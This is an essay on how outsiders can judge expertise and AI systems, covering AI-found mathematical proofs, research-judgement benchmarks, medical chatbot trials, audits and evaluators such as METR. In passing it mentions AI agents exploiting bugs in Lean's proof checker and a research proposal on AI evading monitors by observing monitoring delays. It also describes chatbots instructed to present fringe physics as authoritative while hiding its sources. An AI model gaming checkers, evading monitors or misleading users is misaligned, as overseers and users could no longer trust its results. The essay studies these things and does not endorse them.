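In November, mathematicians used con-leche on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function closely connected with the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge had got Anthropic models to produce the proof, which is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls how people rushed to check it, and writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked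 to.

Garud (2026), in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben*, reports that the proof would fill more than 250,000 ordinary pages and that even its originator didn't yet fully understand it. At 100 pages a day, reading it would take nearly seven years. O'Neil's rule that a proof must convince other mathematicians still holds in a way, but the check is what convinces them, so they know that the theorem is true without knowing why.

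Outsiders may also need the developer's help to run a check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to say anything about the proof until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. There is no sign that the loan affected the result, but it would be better if evaluators didn't have to borrow equipment from the company they are evaluating.

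### A proof that people worked through

The new proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was checked by computer and read by people. The conjecture concerns polynomials, formulas that here take a string of zeros and ones and give a number between 0 and 1. Each zero or one is an input, and its influence is roughly how much the result changes on average when you flip it. The conjecture says that if the result varies a fair amount and the polynomial's degree d is low, at least one input must have a noticeable influence. The proof shows that some input's influence is at least about 1/d⁶.

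This matters because a quantum computer that reads its input T times accepts it with a probability given by a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential input, then the most influential one remaining, and so on until the answer hardly varies. On most inputs, it therefore needs only polynomially more reads than the quantum computer, for example T⁶ instead of 2ᵀ. (The exact power depends on the details of the proof.)

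The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The company shared the proof with four researchers at MIT and Stanford. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), Blanc, Docter and colleagues reorganised it into four main steps and connected each to earlier work. They used Anthropic's public models, and neither company paid them.

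Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, hadn't understood the proof when he announced it on his blog. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) describes himself as "no longer an expert on my own conjecture" but gives two reasons for believing the proof, the Lean certificate and the fact that human experts had gone through it. These reasons support each other well because they would fail in different ways. A computer might check the wrong statement, which people who understand the subject would probably notice. It does, however, check the steps that people skip because they look obvious.

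The experts also gave him a way to understand the proof, which the certificate couldn't. People can misunderstand what a proof means even when it is correct. One computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. A reader without the background could have learned this only from someone who knew the field.

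Cheng's consensus rule would have given a court a clear answer about this proof within days. But when nobody has yet understood a result, experts may have no opinion to report except that it passed the check.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, worry that companies will produce correct proofs that nobody uses. When the company Math, Inc. formalised a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions, the mathematicians already working on it found it easier to throw the AI's code away than to clean it up. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians give similar advice: formal proof should supplement existing practice, and subject experts should guide the libraries. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can demand less of a proof. But most of what people ask AI systems, such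 as whether to have an operation, has no Lean statement, so checking the answers depends much more on human understanding.

### Learning from a stronger player

Chess has no proof checker for most positions, but game results show how strong a player is. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It belonged to no community of players, but people could still judge its strength because it beat the best conventional chess program.

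Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that people might not already have. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. Four players are too few to show how much an average grandmaster would gain, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The study measured whether the players could solve positions chosen to illustrate AlphaZero's ideas, which is easier than using those ideas to win games.

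Still, the grandmasters learned from a stronger source that had never joined their community, which is more than Collins and Evans's rule about downward discrimination would lead one to expect. They couldn't have judged AlphaZero's play in general, but they could study one idea at a time and see whether it worked on the board, much as Hardy checked Ramanujan's formulas. A club player might not be able to follow the same ideas. He could ask one of the four grandmasters to explain them, and her rivals, reputation and public rating would give him some way to judge her.

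## Whether language models can judge experts

Most club players don't know a grandmaster, so they are more likely to ask a chatbot. A patient whose doctors disagree can do the same. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) mentions a suggestion that citizens could use language models to make up for what they don't know about science. Anyone who used a model as an intermediary in this way would need some reason to think it can tell good experts from bad ones.

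Collins and Evans think people acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists, and that reading alone gets them no further than primary source knowledge. A language model seems to have interactional expertise because it has learned to talk about surgery without operating on anyone, and about gravitational waves without building a detector. But it has read far more than any person and has taken part in hardly any of the specialists' conversations. How well it can judge specialists therefore depends a lot on how much of their knowledge is in writing.

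### What specialists don't write down

Collins has doubted the intelligence of machines for decades. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he argued in his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence* that deep learning recognises patterns in past cases but doesn't acquire the social understanding that intelligence depends on. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he gave newer systems more credit because they can potentially keep up with changes in human knowledge by learning from the internet. He still complained that ChatGPT stated fabrications as fluently as facts.

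Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply this view to a fringe paper that Collins once sent to a few gravitational-wave physicists. Its author, a physics professor, attacked the standard way of detecting the waves with laser light in a vacuum. One physicist called the paper professionally done, with clear figures, but none of them wanted to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and the journal's contributors mostly cited one another. The paper also read like a typical cranky attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne think physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small groups, which language models don't take part in.

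However, a model with web search can look up some of these warning signs, such as what an author has published and who cites the journal, probably faster than a physicist can. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar verdicts from written sources, but they object that relying on the statistics of what people write would rule out every radical idea. Physicists who ignore authors they have never heard of run much the same risk, and one of them mentioned the danger of missing "an unknown Einstein".

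The missing conversations would have mattered more in some of the earlier cases than in others. Mbeki could have learned from a model trained on the medical literature what the papers on AZT concluded. But a model would have been no more help than the journals to a congressman asking about Weber in 1991, because physicists hadn't yet published their objections. A model would miss less about new proofs, which mathematicians now discuss on blogs within days, than about LIGO's work, since its physicists still do much of their arguing in private emails.

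Collins and Thorne concede that a model able to handle speech might one day learn from physicists' conversations as Collins did. They think it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, which Collins also lacks.

### Fringe physics from a chatbot

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them answered no. They didn't ask any models about the fringe paper, but they and three colleagues later tested what a model does when someone gives it fringe papers and tells it to trust them.

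For this experiment, Collins and colleagues used viXra, an online archive of alternative physics, much of it by qualified scientists. Physicists chose ten viXra papers about gravitational waves and ten about the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that nobody can yet derive from theory. The team then made two Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users can set up with their own documents and instructions. Both ran on GPT-5.1. The instructions were to treat the ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Experts marked the answers out of ten, along with those of the ordinary GPT-5.1. These are some of their marks:

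| Question | Ordinary GPT-5.1 | Fringe version |
|---|---|---|
| Does a deeper law of physics explain the fine structure constant? | 6 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Can it be written as a closed mathematical expression? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Can it be derived from the best ways of packing objects together? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7 and 9 | 1 and 0 |

The fringe versions gave long, fluent answers. Collins and colleagues see no reason why non-specialists would doubt them, though they didn't test this. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and writing the instructions would take a few more. Someone who came across the finished chatbot couldn't see the instructions.

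The fringe versions were following instructions, so their answers don't show that GPT-5.1 mistakes fringe physics for real physics. Their position was roughly like Mbeki's when he read Brink's manuscript, because an advocate had chosen the papers, but Mbeki, unlike them, could have looked elsewhere. It therefore helps to know who set up a chatbot before asking it about experts.

The ordinary model's results are more encouraging. It rejected the fringe claims, much as the other models rejected the claim about vaccines. On questions like these, where specialists have published plenty, a model can already tell a novice the prevailing view in the field, which is what Cheng wants expert witnesses to tell jurors.

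### Does performance settle the matter?

Some people think that what a model can do, or how it works inside, matters more than how it learned. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* describes an argument by Budding that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, although Davies himself denied that neural networks could. On his definition, tacit knowledge depends on having the right kind of internal structure, so a system could have it without joining a group.

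Collins and Thorne, however, think improving performance can give a false impression of understanding. They tested this with a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box and reveals a goat. Switching to the remaining box raises the contestant's chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. In Collins and Thorne's version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse.

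All 20 models that Collins and Thorne tried in April 2025 advised switching boxes. The ten people whose answers they counted all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, in which case she should usually keep her first box. The difference is striking, even though Collins and Thorne left out four other replies, two of which gave no explanation.

They conclude that models seem to get cleverer because people keep writing down new answers for them to learn. They also expected models to solve the goat puzzle within a year or two, once people had discussed it. Their view is rather hard to test, since they can explain success on any published puzzle the same way. To test it, somebody would have to keep inventing puzzles and try each one on new models before publishing it.

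The mathematics of autumn 2026 is a better test, because nobody had written down a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture for a model to learn. Collins and Thorne accept that machines could contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where specialists agree so completely on procedures that research consists of solving set puzzles. Perhaps mathematics qualifies, since mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. But Collins and Thorne also write that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions, and this now looks wrong. Their argument is stronger about deciding which physicist to trust, because no proof checker can settle that.

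### Passing for a person, and passing for a physicist

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. On the measure that Collins and Evans use in the Imitation Game, that is

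identification ratio = (27 − 73) ÷ 100 = −0.46

Collins scored only −0.22 with the gravitational-wave physicists, but GPT-4.5 had a much easier task. It only had to convince undergraduates and paid online participants that it was human, whereas Collins had to convince members of a small group that he was one of them.

ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, shows how much the judges' knowledge matters. Judges in the same experiment mistook it for the human 23% of the time, a ratio of 0.54. The ratio was 0.86 when sighted people posed as blind, so ELIZA was better at passing for a person than they were at passing for blind. ELIZA understands nothing, but the sighted people faced blind judges, who knew what to ask.

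The result also depends on the instructions a model receives and how long the judges have. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that in earlier work by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4 passed at most 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for real people. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes, which may explain why models did better in shorter tests. But Temtsin used GPT-4, so the model may account for some of the difference from GPT-4.5.

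A test in Finland comes closer to an Imitation Game, because the judges could look for mistakes about a particular language and culture. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a frontier model passed, partly because the judges didn't expect a language model to be so good at Finnish. This is harder than passing for just anyone, but Finns have written much more about being Finnish than gravitational-wave physicists have written about which of their colleagues to believe.

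Collins and his colleagues have put a specialist question to a panel of models, though not in a proper game. The question, taken from his first game, was about a wave that makes a ring of particles grow and shrink. Most of the answers were bland descriptions of how detectors like LIGO work. Some contained bizarre suggestions that overlooked basic facts, such as that nobody can turn a large detector to face another way.

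They also asked models to write up a discovery by LIGO for a physics journal. The supposed discovery was a black hole of 1,000 solar masses with a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling around it. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected the pair, because the frequency of their gravitational waves would be too low.

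Collins would probably have done better on both questions, but he wrote them and knew that the answers came from models. The models were also asked to write an article, and weren't asked whether the discovery was real. A fairer test would mix models' answers with physicists' and have specialists mark them all blind, as they did with Collins's answers in 2015. The questions would have to be new, since models may have read the old ones.

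### Choosing between research proposals

A model that passed such a test might still choose badly between two physicists, just as a fluent person might. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested choices directly. AI companies hope to use AI for AI safety research, which requires recognising which ideas are worth pursuing.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write 135 proposals for safety research. One proposal was to test whether an AI system evades its monitors better when it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from one to five, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about both scores.

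Other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that researcher, favoured the same proposal in their scores about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. None of the other 18 models was clearly better than guessing.

Fable 5's lead may be partly luck. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score 60% or more about 4% of the time. If 19 people did this, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one would score that high. But Fable 5 probably has some real ability, because it improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

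The researchers' 77% describes unusually clear cases. Before they discussed the proposals, and without any selection for confidence, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was 68% for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion, and higher still when the gap between the scores was large. On most pairs, even a perfect judge could not have agreed with all the researchers.

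Nobody has carried out all these proposals to see which were best, so the test measures agreement with researchers' opinions. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The researchers also had only about six minutes to score each proposal and four to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* thought that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

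Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with AI safety. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the pairs written in answer to the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct choices.

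Two other tests found weaknesses in models' research judgement. *TastyBench* found models poor at predicting how quickly papers gather citations, though its authors suspect that citations are a flawed measure. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same broad topics as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind in their chances of success and least in presentation.

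This is roughly what Collins would predict. The topics in a field are easy to find in its papers, but researchers often learn which approaches are worth trying from colleagues whose failed attempts were never published. But the test can't show that this is the reason, because the models may instead have been worse at working out which approaches would succeed.

### Finding mistakes

Models can be much better at finding mistakes than at choosing between research proposals. For instance, they have found bugs in the program that checks Lean proofs. Anyone can confirm such a bug by checking whether the program accepts a false proof. No similar test would show which of two proposals is better before someone does the research.

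Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions to find out why they disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A model could help with both by quoting the passage or naming the earlier paper, which the researchers could look up. But in 23% of cases, they had different expectations, for example about how widely a technique would work, and in 21%, they gave different weight to criteria such as importance and novelty. A model can offer an opinion on these too, but the researchers would have no quick way to check it.

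A model that looks for mistakes may also find some that aren't there. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested models on research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The verdicts of Llama 3.3, an older open model, depended heavily on its instructions. With ordinary instructions, it caught only 5% of the proposals that experts considered weak and approved all the sound ones. When told to judge more aggressively, it caught 56% of the weak proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

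False alarms are a nuisance to a specialist, who can check ten objections and discard the seven that are wrong. A patient can't check them, so if he asks a chatbot to criticise his surgeon's recommendation, he may get ten plausible objections and lose confidence in a good surgeon. If he asks it to explain why the surgeon is right, its answer may be just as plausible.

He could at least describe both recommendations to the chatbot without saying which he prefers, then start again with the order reversed. If its choice changes, he should ignore it. Otherwise, he can ask which factual claims the choice depends on. If one is that surgery gives better survival, he can ask for the trials that support this and take them to both doctors, who are much better placed than he is to notice if the chatbot has misread them.

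## Credentials, certificates and audits for AI

Unlike both doctors, the chatbot has no licence to practise medicine, although it could probably pass the exams they took. An American state licenses a doctor only after she has passed national exams and treated patients under supervision for at least a year. During that time, senior doctors can see whether she notices what a frightened patient leaves out, which a written exam can't test.

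A licence also belongs to one continuing person. If a surgeon injures patients in one state and moves to another, her new hospital has to look her up in a national database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. A medical board can take away her licence, so she has a career to lose. These checks don't always work, since boards can be slow and a hospital may let a bad surgeon resign quietly. Still, a licence gives a patient much more to go on than an exam score.

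### From the exam to the patient

The AI counterpart of an exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A benchmark score doesn't require supervised practice or come with a licence that can be revoked, and it applies to only one version of a model. Exams work fairly well for people because a student who knows enough medicine to pass has usually also spent years on hospital wards, whereas a model can pass without ever having dealt with a patient.

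In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much this matters. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on what each patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Then 1,298 people in Britain played the patients. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest relied on whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

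| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right action about as often as people with one, and they were better at naming conditions.

People missed the right answer for two reasons. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary information. People also had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, roughly a third of them right, and people's final lists were only slightly more accurate.

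Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to get emergency care. One participant, asked to justify a choice, said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have deliberately held back some information and later used it to check the model's suggestions, a clever way for a novice to test a source.

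The models' exam results were a poor guide to how well people did when using them. On licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, the models usually beat the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it were less than 20% accurate. Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with patients simulated by another language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

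The researchers ran the experiment between August and October 2024, and today's models are far stronger than those they tested. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or widen the gap between exam results and results in use. The participants were also acting, and someone with a real headache may describe it more fully.

Better interviewing might recover some of the missing information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin after somebody has put the patient's problem into words, which is normally part of a doctor's job. It cites a 1975 study in which doctors read the referral letters of 80 new patients and took their histories. For 66 patients, the diagnosis at that point matched the one the doctors finally accepted.

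*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger study, supports this. In it, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google system. The version that let the user lead the conversation did worst. The versions that drew out more information first included the right diagnosis, meaning the one participants reported hearing from a clinician, in their top five 72% to 78% of the time. The system also beat doctors who read the same conversations but couldn't ask the patients anything. However, Breda and colleagues scored the system's list, not what people did with it. Bean's participants often failed to choose well from two suggestions, and choosing from five may be no easier.

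Other recent results are mixed. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), trainee doctors diagnosed 48% of 60 difficult cases by questioning a simulated patient, while AI models averaged 27%. Microsoft's system, however, did far better than physicians on hard cases, so the result seems to depend heavily on the system and the test. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6% of clear emergencies. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes some of that failure to the format of the test.

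### Certificates for products and companies

Clearance as a medical device is closer to a licence. The US Food and Drug Administration clears a particular product for a stated use, and the maker can lose the right to sell it. But clearance often doesn't require supervised practice, because a maker can usually win it by showing that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. A general chatbot ordinarily needs no clearance if its developer doesn't market it for diagnosis or treatment, even if millions of people use it for those purposes.

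ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how they assess its risks. A certifier inspects the organisation and can later withdraw the certificate. The certificate stays with the company rather than with any particular model, and certification doesn't require anyone to observe the company's models at work with patients. A company could follow all its procedures and still release a model that gives bad medical advice.

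The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants. The provider has to show that its system meets rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists, providers assess their own systems. AI in medical devices generally needs an outside assessor, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. Providers have something to lose, because authorities can order a system off the market. The closest equivalent to supervised practice is monitoring after sale, which the provider does itself. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

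### Who audits, and against what?

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 7 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (Cooley, 2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to the software vendor Carahsoft.

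The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. But much of that compliance consists of writing, publishing and following the developer's own framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor will catch a developer that ignores its framework, but may have to pass one whose framework is lax. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that auditors must look for "material gaps". If auditors read that phrase broadly, they could object to a weak framework as well as to a failure to follow it.

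Even a narrow audit requirement goes further than the laws in California and New York, which are otherwise very similar to Illinois's, according to DLA Piper (2026). But the penalties are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company large enough to need an audit, a first fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

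In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so they may hire auditors a month before there is a standard to audit against.

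People who sell audits complain that the Accord leaves auditors unregulated. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both would gain from rules that kept out cheaper rivals, but a large experiment in India shows that undercutting is a real danger.

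### When the audited company pays

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Members of an audit team needed degrees in relevant subjects, and the team had to renew its certification every two years and could lose it for a false report. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

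Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories for the new system. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose figures best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

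Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some factories under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell just within the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of factories as over the particle limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

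The factories responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. These faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations.

Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, but they think the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. They warn that the results may not hold in other industries.

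Gujarat's old audit system is a warning about credentials. Its auditors had qualifications and a licence they could lose, but the threat of losing it meant little while nobody repeated their measurements.

Neither Illinois nor the Accord adopts Gujarat's main reforms. In both schemes the company chooses its auditor and presumably pays it, and neither scheme appears to include back-checks or extra pay for accuracy. The Illinois rule about financial interests would stop an auditor from owning shares in a developer, but the auditor could still hope to be rehired the next year. Clients also choose and pay the auditors for ISO certificates. Duflo and colleagues list ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, among the markets where this happens.

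The Gujarat audit scheme would be hard to copy for AI. There are only a handful of large AI developers, and they would resist showing their secrets to a randomly chosen auditor. A back-check also needs something definite to repeat. A second team could re-examine a random fifth of an auditor's findings about whether a company followed its framework. It is harder to see how to pay auditors for accuracy about whether a model is safe, because no instrument gives the true reading.

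An industry body might supply part of what is missing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. If such a body collected fees from every developer and assigned the testers itself, no developer could shop around for a lenient one. But the developers would still jointly fund the body, so it might be lenient with all of them.

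### When the model changes

An audit of an AI model can go out of date quickly, because the company could replace the model a month after the auditor finishes. The new model may have different strengths and faults, even if users see the same name. A doctor also changes as she learns and ages, but slowly enough that her patients' experience last year is a decent guide to her work this year.

Under the Illinois law, a developer must publish a new report on its risk assessments when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, but the outside audit stays annual. The developer will probably be the one to decide, at least initially, which modifications are substantial. American medical device makers can get a plan for future changes approved in advance, including the tests that each update must pass. This suits software that looks for one disease in one kind of scan, but such a plan would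 be much harder to write for a chatbot that people ask about all kinds of subjects.

The more closely a certificate describes a particular model, the sooner it goes out of date. Because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate describes the company, it can remain valid through any number of updates, but a patient can learn very little from it about the answer on his screen.

A developer can put thousands of exam questions to a new model overnight, whereas no hospital could make its surgeons resit their exams every month. Such testing isn't enough, because in Bean's experiment exam questions didn't predict how well people did with a model's help. Repeating that experiment would take another thousand people and several weeks, and the original results appeared in a journal more than a year after the tests. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the same difficulty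 for audits, since the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A hospital choosing a chatbot in 2026 could read a careful trial of GPT-4o, but it would still need somebody to test the model it was about to buy.

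## Independent evaluators and expert panels for AI

The hospital could look for an organisation that specialises in testing new models, but the best-known ones aren't mainly concerned with patients. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, mostly test whether the newest models could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon or working against the people who run them. Voters and ministers can't test for this themselves, so they depend on what developers tell them and on a few evaluators like these.

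### What an evaluator has to know

The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anyone who has helped build a language model has contributory expertise in machine learning. METR's staff use similar skills when they design software tasks and run models on them. They can usually see for themselves whether the model succeeded on these tasks.

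AISI has a private set of test questions about general biology, experimental design and laboratory techniques. Only someone with contributory expertise in biology can write good questions like these and say what the right answers are. A machine-learning engineer can then run the test, but she would need some interactional expertise in biology to judge from a score how dangerous the model is.

People with doctorates in biology average 40–50% on these questions. According to the AI Security Institute, a model first beat them in 2024, and newer models are far ahead. These scores don't show that the models would be better biologists. The doctorate holders' low average probably reflects how specialised they are, since someone who has spent ten years on yeast may know little about viruses. Written questions also don't test the tacit part of laboratory techniques.

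A model that outscores the specialists is also harder to grade. When it disagrees with the official answer, that answer may be wrong, and the people who wrote it may no longer be able to tell. If most strong models get nearly everything right, the test also stops showing which is strongest.

Some evaluators bring referred expertise. Anthropic's evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff presumably rely partly on experience of examining other kinds of company. The idea of putting evaluators inside an AI company is also borrowed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared it to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. A bank supervisor would quickly notice that a company had shown her only the files that suited it, but she would need help to know which training records were missing. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, a platform for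 sharing AI models, has said that access isn't enough and evaluators' expertise matters too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on staffing, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

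Eleven weeks is much less time than Collins spent among physicists, but METR's staff had much less to learn because they already worked on language models. They needed something closer to local discrimination, such as knowing which of Anthropic's internal figures its own researchers trusted, and they could reasonably hope to learn that in the time they had.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they never used the unreleased models and hadn't asked to. They were like an accountant who reads a company's books and questions its managers but doesn't visit the warehouse.

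Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, where somebody can grade the result. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main calculation used an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the same index gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

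METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the evaluators were confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in computing power. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a model to train.

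The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list what was missing, but it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

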